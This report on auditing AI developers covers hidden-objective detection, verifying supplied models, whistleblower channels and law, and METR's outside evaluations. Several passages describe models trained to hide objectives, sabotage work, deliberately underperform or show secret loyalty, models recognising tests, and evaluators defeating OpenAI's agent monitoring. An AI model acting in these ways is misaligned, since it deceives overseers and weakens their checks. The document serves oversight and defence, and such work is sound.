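The three most successful tools used a second AI to write many varied prompts. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Tools for reading internal activity helped with some models. For example, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder added, but in 15 with the best prompting tools. The attempt to make models more honest backfired because they often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent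 the agent after false leads.

The agent's success rate varied widely between models. Across all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The scoring was also generous, because a reviewer who takes ten accusations to the board, nine of them false, will lose the board's trust.

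In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models report their hidden behaviours. They trained many variants of one model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained a small add-on that made the variants describe what they had learned. The add-on also works on other variants of the same model. An agent using it succeeded on 59% of attempts at the AuditBench models, slightly above the best figure in the table. A replica of the 2025 model revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours with the add-on and two without it, but never stated the objective behind them.

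The add-on gave some signal on a problem that ten other methods had failed to solve. In an earlier game run by the UK AI Security Institute, auditors could not reliably identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. With the add-on, these models described doing this in 33.0% of their answers. However, models with other planted behaviours falsely claimed it in 15.8% of theirs, so a single confession is weak evidence that a model is deliberately doing badly.

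The newest method, from November 2026, retrains the model a little. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, showed models examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small part of each model to change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more readily. They measured this with a ratio:

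recovery = behaviour score after partial retraining ÷ behaviour score after full retraining

Retraining 5% of the parameters in Alibaba's Qwen3.6 gave a recovery of 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code, a behaviour that an earlier search of many prompts had already found. The recovery was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found. The method also distinguished five models with planted behaviours from matching models without them, which ten prompting methods had failed to do.

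The reviewer needs to guess roughly what the behaviour is, but doesn't need to know when it appears. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### What changes in a real company

Researchers planted most of these behaviours, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually during training. Karvonen and colleagues asked AI agents to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviours that had arisen naturally. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity, all successful in earlier auditing games, did not improve the predictions. Predicting the effect of a new prompt is a different task from finding a hidden objective, but the result is a reason not to assume that success in the games will carry over to accidental faults.

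This objection is weaker when the reviewer suspects deliberate misconduct, because a dishonest team would have planted the objective, just as researchers building a benchmark do. But the dishonest team has more reason to hide it well. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, auditors used five standard questioning methods on secretly loyal models. Even when they knew whom a model favoured, but not what triggered its loyalty, they exposed the loyalty in at most 17% of attempts with any one method.

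In most of these games, the auditors also knew that there was something to find. A company's reviewer doesn't know that, so false alarms matter much more. Suppose that ten of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and that an audit detects 60% of those ten but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. It will flag six models correctly and about 50 wrongly, so only about one flag in nine will be right. Passing the audit is useful evidence but doesn't clear a model, because it lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 1% to about 0.4%.

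In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two that they had not trained to do so. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits before release, examined all five with the help of an automated agent and identified every model correctly within two hours. Bowman was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs, but also found some worrying behaviour in the other two models.

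The automated agent's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but its summary of thousands of conversations left that evidence out. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A reviewer should therefore ask for the worst transcripts as well as the average score.

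These sabotaging models did not try to hide what they were doing, so the test provides little evidence about models that do. They also misbehaved mostly during Anthropic's internal work and some other coding tasks. An outside reviewer who tested them only as an ordinary customer might have found nothing.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic found signs in Claude's internal activity that it recognised a test on 26% of the problems in a common programming benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that such figures are better for comparing situations than for measuring how often a model recognises a test. The difference is still a good reason for reviewers to test models on real tasks from the company's own work.

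### The right model and the right data

A team acting in bad faith can defeat all these methods by supplying a harmless model in place of the one it uses. So, as with the compute records, the reviewer should go to the staff who run the company's machines and choose the model from their list of every saved version.

The reviewer can then check that the copy matches the running model by using a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing even one weight changes the code. Infrastructure staff calculate the code for the file that is running, at a time the research group did not choose, and the reviewer calculates it for the copy. If the codes match, the weights are the same.

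A small add-on file or a set of standing instructions can change a model's behaviour considerably, so the reviewer needs these as well as the weights, each with its own code. The reviewer should run the tests on machines that the research group can't watch or alter. Otherwise the group could learn the questions, or have a different model answer them.

A hash can't show which data produced the model, so the reviewer needs the training job's own record of the files it read and versions of the model saved during training. The reviewer can start from one saved version, repeat a short stretch of training with the recorded data, and compare the result with the next saved version. Tiny differences are normal because chips don't always add numbers in the same order. A large difference means the record is incomplete or wrong.

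Repeating an entire large training run would cost too much, but repeating randomly chosen parts still helps. If a team added secret examples during five of 100 equal stretches, repeating 20 at random would include at least one of the five about 68% of the time. Comparing the repeated stretches with the originals might still miss a small change, so the reviewer should also repeat any stretch where the compute records look odd.

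For a serious audit, a reviewer should require the model's weights, the training data from every stage, the saved versions, and permission to retrain a copy. The reviewer also needs to know what instructions and tools staff use with the model and what kinds of task they give it. If the company only lets the reviewer chat with the model, the reviewer should report that the audit could detect obvious misbehaviour but probably not a well-hidden objective. Whether an outside reviewer can get more access than that depends on their agreement with the company.

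### What the model reveals about the team

Finding a strange behaviour doesn't prove that anyone intended it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. Descriptions of its internal activity kept referring to the user's supposed native language, well before the model switched. These descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but mistakenly left the answers in the original language.

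To judge the team, the reviewer has to trace the behaviour to the data, find out who added it and when, and compare this with the team's entry in the project register. A model with a planted objective may be a legitimate test model that the team registered in advance. If the team described the same model as an ordinary assistant and left the relevant data out of its records, an innocent explanation is much less likely.

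The identity checks can provide clearer evidence of misconduct than the tests do. If the codes don't match, someone may only have sent last week's version, and the reviewer should be able to check that quickly against the saved versions. But if the team knowingly supplied a different model, it has deceived the reviewer, even if neither model has a hidden objective.

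## Hearing from staff who know

A reviewer may need weeks to discover that a team has mislabelled a training job or handed over the wrong model. The people who did it already know, and the colleagues who set up the machines or prepared the data may know too. If one of them speaks up, the reviewer can learn in an afternoon which job to examine, who ordered it and what it was for.

Staff can report only what they understand, and their reports help only if they reach someone who will act on them. The engineer on the example company's reasoning project reported the monitor's failures only to the manager who then hid them from the panel. Staff are also a poor source when a danger arises from two projects combined and no single team can see both, or when the few people who know about a danger all want the work to continue.

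Some reports are mistaken or malicious. A colleague might see a registered test model and think someone is really trying to build an AI with a secret loyalty. A reviewer can therefore use a report to decide where to look, but still has to check it against the records.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

AI companies publish no figures on how often their staff report harmful research, so the best evidence comes from studies of fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about cases they have investigated. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, and internal audit, the next most common source, exposed 15%. Employees sent 55% of the tips, so they helped to expose about 24% of all the frauds (0.43 × 0.55).

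Organisations with a hotline or another formal channel lost a median of $100,000 per fraud and took 11 months to detect it. The others lost $150,000 and took 17 months. The channel may not explain the whole difference, since an organisation that sets one up probably has better controls in general. The sample also excludes undetected frauds, because it consists of cases submitted by examiners.

Seniority made a large difference. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of eight months, and frauds by owners and executives lasted 23.

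*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) looked at larger cases, mostly ones where shareholders accused the company itself of misleading them. The researchers began with shareholder lawsuits against American companies with more than $750 million in assets, removed those that looked frivolous, and kept 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004. For each one they read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, 7%. The figure for employees may be too low, because a journalist or regulator who got the credit may have had a secret tip from an employee.

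In 82% of the cases where the name of the employee who spoke up was known, the employee alleged being fired, being forced out or having their duties changed significantly. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to speak up. Under American law, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, and employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14% of the others. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect, although their data covered only the first years after the change.

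The same economists later estimated how much corporate fraud goes undetected. In 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed in a scandal that also destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors. Journalists, investors and the new auditors examined these companies with unusual suspicion. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared how often frauds begun before the scandal were exposed at these companies and at companies with other auditors.

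Suppose that old frauds emerge at three in every 100 former Andersen clients and at one in every 100 other companies. If the two groups were equally dishonest beforehand, and the extra scrutiny found everything, then ordinary scrutiny finds one fraud in three. The actual estimate was also about one in three, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. Since the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds, the true share may be lower. The economists could then estimate the total:

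share of companies committing fraud = share committing fraud that comes to light ÷ chance that a fraud comes to light

The economists concluded that about 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Their estimate depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier research and their own comparisons support. So most corporate fraud seems to stay hidden despite auditors, regulators and rewards for informants.

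### Why fraud is an imperfect guide

Fraud usually has a victim who may notice the missing money. Customers and suppliers sent almost a third of the tips in ACFE's survey, but a secret research project has no customers. An accountant who finds a forged invoice knows that it is wrong, whereas a researcher who finds that a model is very persuasive may reasonably think it an interesting experiment. No government will recover money from a dangerous but lawful project and share it with the person who reported it.

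Many AI researchers also own shares in their employer, and few people would risk losing a large stake to stay free to criticise the company. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

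Other differences should make AI staff more willing to speak. Good researchers can find another job quickly, and some joined the field because they worried about its dangers. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. We therefore can't assume that employees will expose 17% or 24% of harmful projects. It is safer to conclude from fraud cases that staff who come forward often suffer for it, and that executives' misconduct takes longest to find.

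### A reporting channel, step by step

Suppose an engineer who maintains the example company's machines notices that a customer service job keeps reading files of political survey answers. The engineer doesn't know that the six researchers are using the job to train their persuasion model.

The engineer first needs to know whether the company's policy covers them and their concern. A good policy protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and requires only that they reasonably believe something is wrong. It should cover dangers and broken safety commitments as well as crimes, because the engineer doesn't know whether anyone has broken the law.

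The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the policies of nine AI companies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. None of the other five (xAI, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai) scored above 1.0. The institute gave zero wherever it had no information, so a low score can mean a bad policy or a private one. The scores also describe written policies, which may differ from how companies treat people.

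All four leading companies got full marks for protecting staff who report breaches of safety commitments. But in OpenAI's survey answers, the list of people protected from retaliation left out former employees, and the list of reportable concerns left out misleading regulators, evaluators or the public about what its AI can do. Some of that deception would be illegal and so reportable under another heading, but employees would have to work that out themselves.

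Next, the engineer has to decide whether to give a name. Anonymity gives less protection than it seems to if only seven people can see the log. It also makes the investigation harder unless the investigator can send follow-up questions without learning who will answer them. Only Anthropic got full marks for a system of this kind, although OpenAI also told the institute that it accepts anonymous reports and uses technical measures to protect them. The company can hide where a report came from by adding the suspicious job to that month's random checks, so that the six researchers have no reason to ask who reported it.

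The report should go to someone outside the research group, but many people will tell their boss instead. Among whistleblowers in ACFE's survey who didn't use a formal channel, 32% went first to a direct supervisor. Managers should have to pass on any safety concern in writing within a couple of days, with a copy to the person who raised it. This rule would have made it harder for the manager on the reasoning project to suppress the engineer's warning.

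Before the team hears about the inquiry, the person who receives the report has to make sure that nobody can delete the logs. An investigator with no ties to the team can then compare the job with the project register, ask for the model and question the researchers. The researchers should get a chance to explain before anyone reaches a conclusion. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that their investigators can open a case without management's approval, even against senior managers, and can hire outside experts.

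The company should update the engineer while it investigates. People who get no answer tend to assume nobody is doing anything, and may take the story to a journalist. The institute looked for an acknowledgement within seven days and an account of the findings within three months, and only OpenAI got full marks for both. The account can be brief and reveal no secrets, as in "We examined the job and stopped it."

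An engineer who raises a concern may face retaliation long after the case has closed, such as a poor appraisal or a smaller bonus. Someone outside the engineer's department should check the engineer's pay, appraisals and duties for at least a year. None of the nine companies scored any points for doing this.

If the chief executive ordered the persuasion model, everyone who has handled the report so far may work for the person being reported. The engineer then needs a way to reach a board committee directly. OpenAI and Google got full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about executives, and Anthropic and Meta got zero. Meta is developing a protocol that would send all reports of catastrophic risk to an internal governance group, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, which would work badly for a report about the chief AI officer.

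When the board fails too, the engineer can turn to a regulator, which can receive the details in confidence. A newspaper article about a dangerous technique might help others copy it. Some policies also protect disclosure to the press as a last resort. Google got full marks for this protection, OpenAI got half, and Anthropic and Meta got none.

A board can't tell from a policy whether the reporting channel works. If a research group of 1,000 people files no reports in a year, either nothing is wrong or nobody trusts the system. The institute gave every company zero for measuring how well its channel performs, though it says that firms such as Microsoft and Siemens publish yearly statistics. It also suggests surveying staff anonymously, with a target of at least 70% agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The board could get the results by team, because a good average might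 hide one team that is afraid to speak up.

### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53 contains the most specific protection for AI staff. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's AI safety rules. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true.

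The law's protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Changes to the bill removed contractors from the protection, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

Large developers must also run an internal channel where these employees can report anonymously. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and give officers and directors a quarterly summary, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. This is useful, but the staff who decide what goes into the summary may still work for the accused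 officer.

SB 53 would probably not protect the engineer at the example company. The engineer's job is to look after machines, not manage safety risks, and a persuasion model probably falls outside the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. As LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry. However, it protects reports of what the employee reasonably believes to be a breach of the law, and building the model may be legal.

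The European Union's rules cover more people. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and lets them go straight to a public authority. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act, from August 2026 under its original timetable. But the directive protects only reports about breaches of EU law, and the AI Act exempts research done before a system reaches the market. An engineer in Europe who reported the persuasion model because they reasonably but wrongly thought it was illegal should still be protected, but might not be if they knew it was lawful and reported it because it was dangerous. The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers lists annually reminding staff of the whistleblower policy as an example of a healthy risk culture.

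The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in 2025, and in June 2026 two of them proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. This text would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. The amendment would also cover contractors. The engineer would have a much better case under this wording than under SB 53. Both measures were still proposals in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen them.

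Courts act slowly, and even a worker who wins may have spent years out of a job. SB 53 lets a successful plaintiff recover legal fees, which makes it easier to find a lawyer. It also makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee has to show that their report probably contributed to the dismissal, and the company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

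### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang was a programme manager.

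OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It did not publish the details or connect the dismissals with METR.

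*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the four-page letter and social media posts in which the researchers gave their side. Korbak reported being told, orally but not in writing, that the reason for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company's reason was that Wang had opened an executive's email. According to Wang, OpenAI had granted access to the email for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on a request to remove that access.

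Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models easy to monitor. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The three also denied leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to the press. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. A company may have good reasons not to publish a personnel file, and someone with sincere concerns about safety can still mishandle a secret. But an employer that wanted to remove a critic would probably cite a rule violation too. An independent investigator could make progress by reading the messages to METR, comparing them with the written policy, and checking whether OpenAI had treated other employees who did similar things the same way.

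The letter says that the dismissals, and what OpenAI said about them, have made current employees afraid to speak. The three authors have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because an employee with a concern now has to consider that a search of their past emails might turn up a broken rule. Even if the dismissals were entirely justified, staff can't tell what conduct is safe because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details.

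Communication with outside reviewers may suffer even more. METR's investigators got a much fuller set of transcripts from OpenAI after pointing out that the first was incomplete. Exchanges like that depend on employees who will discuss what is missing. An employee who fears dismissal will answer only the exact question asked and send everything to a lawyer first. The three researchers also worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

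Whistleblower protection might not cover staff who talk to METR. METR is a private organisation, so it is not among the recipients that SB 53 lists. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law, and METR is not one of those either.

Before work begins, a company can reduce the problem by agreeing with the outside reviewer on a written list of what the contact may share. Someone should be available to rule on doubtful cases within a day. A board committee should see the evidence before the company dismisses anyone who has recently reported a concern or worked with an outside reviewer. The company can still suspend a suspected leaker's access the same day and decide about the job later.

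### How many people have to know

Suppose that each person who knows about a harmful project has a 5% chance of reporting it at some point, whatever the others do. If *n* people know, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.95^*n*

This is 87% with 40 people and 19% with four. It would be 26% for the six researchers on the persuasion project. A secret project therefore looks hard to keep quiet if it is large and fairly easy if it is small.

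The calculation assumes that people decide independently, and they often don't. They may all have heard the same false explanation or fear the same manager. Each may assume that someone else has already reported the problem. ACFE's figures suggest that the number of people involved can matter little when they share an interest. Frauds by three or more people lasted a median of 12 months, the same as frauds by one person.

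Suppose instead that in half of all projects the staff trust the reporting channel and each has a 10% chance of using it, while in the other half they are too frightened to report anything. The average is still 5% per person. But with 40 people, the chance of at least one report falls from 87% to 49%, and even 1,000 people could not raise it above 50%. With four people, it falls only from 19% to 17%. So a board should not be reassured by the size of a project until it knows whether the staff are afraid to report.

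A single event can also change how willing all staff are to speak up. If a dismissal cut each person's chance of speaking up from 5% to 2.5%, the chance of hearing from at least one of 40 people would drop from 87% to 64%.

AI agents reduce the number of staff who know about misconduct. If agents take over the work of 36 of the 40 staff, the chance that anyone reports it falls from 87% to 19%, even if each of the remaining four is as likely to report as before. Those four may also know less, because nobody has read most of the agents' work.

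The company could tell its AI agents to report suspicious work to someone outside the team. But copies of one model will probably miss the same dangers, so a thousand of them don't provide a thousand independent checks. Whoever controls the agents' instructions or training could also switch the reporting off. And if agents carry out a million tasks a month and wrongly report one in 10,000, reviewers will have 100 false alarms to check every month. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI mentioned research on training agents to report their own misbehaviour, but an agent that does this might still not report a harmful order from its user.

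For now, a company that automates a restricted project should decide how many people must still understand the project's purpose, and choose some of them from outside the research group. Four people with different managers and a reporting channel they trust might each have a 20% chance of reporting. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 59%, higher than the 49% chance with 40 people who may all be afraid of the same executive.

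## Choosing between inside and outside reviewers

Staff who report a harmful project need a reviewer who can read the project's files and won't suppress the findings. A company can set up an internal audit team, ask an outside organisation for an opinion on documents it sends, or let outside evaluators work in its offices.

| | Internal audit | Outside review of documents | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
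| Access | Everything, if the board insists | What the company sends, plus answers to questions | Close to that of the company's own safety staff |
| Expertise | Knows the company well, but may lack AI specialists | AI specialists who know the company only on paper | AI specialists who get to know the company over months |
| Independence | On the company's payroll | Separate employer, but wants more invitations | Separate employer, but wants to stay and may befriend the staff |
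| Power to publish | Usually none | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

### Internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that large companies often divide responsibility for risk among three groups. The people who make the product carry the main responsibility. Specialists in areas such as security and law advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal audit takes no part in the work, so it can tell the board whether the other two groups are managing the risks properly. At the example company, the review panel judges the projects it receives, and internal audit would check whether the panel receives every project it should.

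Schuett expects internal auditors to find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and offer staff another place to report concerns. But audits slow people down, auditors can come to serve senior managers' interests, and the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice. Fraud data also support modest expectations, since internal audit exposed only about a third as many cases in ACFE's survey as tips did.

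In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Francesca Gomez and colleagues compare three things an auditor could examine. Testing the models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists, and the results go out of date quickly because models and the attacks on them keep changing. Auditing the systems around the models means checking access controls, logs, monitoring and security, and ordinary IT auditors can do much of this work. Auditing governance means checking who may approve a project and whether warnings reach the board. It costs the least, and its findings stay valid the longest because these arrangements seldom change.

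Only the audit of systems would have much chance of exposing the persuasion model, because an auditor who compared the customer service project's compute with its declared work would have a reason to ask questions. An auditor who tested the example company's released models would never come across the persuasion model, and one who studied governance would find a conscientious panel that had never heard of it. The board could therefore get a good report from the cheapest kind of audit even if the company had a serious undeclared project.

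Few people understand both auditing and AI training, so Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists. This person can see the most sensitive material and decide how much of it each specialist needs. For the riskiest files, the company can provide a "clean room", where specialists read the material under controlled conditions.

A yearly audit would be too slow for much of this work. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out about every 110 days, so more than three could appear between yearly audits. They recommend different frequencies for different subjects. A company might audit its board's procedures once a year and check continuously that its logs are complete.

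Senior managers can influence internal auditors without bribing them. If the chief executive sets the audit budget and the head of audit's bonus, the auditors may avoid examining the AI team and choose less sensitive subjects, such as travel expenses. The board can reduce this danger by appointing and paying the head of audit itself and approving the audit plan. But even auditors who are willing to challenge managers normally report only to the board. If the board ignores their findings, the public won't learn about them unless an auditor becomes a whistleblower.

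### What METR learned as its access grew

Outside reviewers can tell the public what they find, but they can only examine what the company lets them see. METR's work at Anthropic is the best record of how outside review changes as reviewers get more access.

In August 2025 Anthropic sent METR the full draft of a report on "sabotage", meaning harmful actions its models might take on their own that could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic thought the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. METR also received internal test data and a critique of the draft by a separate Anthropic team. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low and described in detail how the investigators had reached that view.

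METR's main tool was a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had trained a model to conceal a dangerous ability. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing down suspicious reasoning. Such penalties are also the problem in the example company's reasoning project. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

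Nobody outside Anthropic could have found this mistake by reading the draft. METR asked a good question, and Anthropic's own staff found the mistake while answering it. This method works well with a company that wants to be accurate, but a dishonest company could have repeated its first answer.

METR tried to guard against this by interviewing employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had managed only one interview by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for the newer models. For many claims, it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith.

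Anthropic could check METR's review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, but it made no changes. METR also assessed Anthropic's redactions, including whether the stated reasons were sound and whether the missing details affected any disagreement. It found the redactions justified on balance. Readers couldn't judge the missing text themselves, so it was useful to have the opinion of an outsider who had read it.

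For the four-company report of May 2026, METR gathered its own evidence by testing the companies' internal models and reading the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its secrets the public report could include. The companies saw the public version a week before publication but had no right to approve it, a right that some of METR's earlier agreements had given them.

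METR made other concessions to get this cooperation. Because companies could drop out silently, readers can't tell how many began the exercise. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided drawing attention to differences between the companies. METR explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies.

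Each of these choices might be reasonable in a pilot study, but together they make the report poor evidence about which company has the worst practices, what a regulator might most want to know. They also explain why a company might accept an evaluator without expecting much embarrassment.

### The November 2026 assessment

METR's next large assessment examined the speed of research at Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks on it, from August to October 2026, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they studied test results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and employee surveys. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the team was equivalent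 to about two and a half full-time people.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. The main evidence was an index combining many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the lower figure might have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than competitors' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

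METR had agreed to let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so Anthropic could remove most of the key evidence from the published version. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

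Readers therefore know roughly how large the gap is, but they can't repeat the analysis. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to share the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote on 4 December that the redacted information was too sensitive to share, but accepted "that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Journalists and academics have even less power than a parliamentary committee to make a company share such a report.

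Access still allowed METR to correct the public record. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two in its public risk report in August. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Fifteen interviews are enough to learn how a company measures its progress, but not to find a hidden project. If six people in a research group of 1,000 know about a harmful project, a random sample of 15 has only about a 9% chance of including at least one of them, and that person would have to answer honestly. METR wasn't looking for hidden projects, so the small sample isn't a fault in its work, but it is a reason not to treat the assessment as evidence that there are none.

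### Evaluators with desks and laptops

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive it. Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

METR's team has six members. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Anthropic gives the team company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly the same as its own risk assessment teams have, and encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as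 customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

As written, these terms are much better than those of the November assessment, which let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public. In practice, the improvement depends on how Anthropic interprets the categories. Almost any useful fact about a model's training might reveal something about its architecture, so the outcome of the first few disputes will matter more than the wording of the terms.

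Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and has held early talks with Hugging Face and others. A variety of evaluators helps because METR, by its own account, lacks expertise in weapons. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told reporters that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

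Accenture's position is more awkward, because Anthropic pays it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a shared fund or the government, and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. The fee is probably trivial for a firm of Accenture's size. A bigger concern is that a harsh report about Claude would hurt Accenture's sales, because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell AI services to businesses and train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude.

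Anthropic's mix of evaluators fits the AI Evaluator Forum's request for several organisations with different expertise. But Accenture's partnership with Anthropic appears to break the forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company they evaluate, even if Accenture's evaluators work separately from its sales staff.

Other companies have let outsiders in for particular tasks. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. In October 2026 METR published the results of another visit, which are listed in its *Updates*. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and they found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, also with success.

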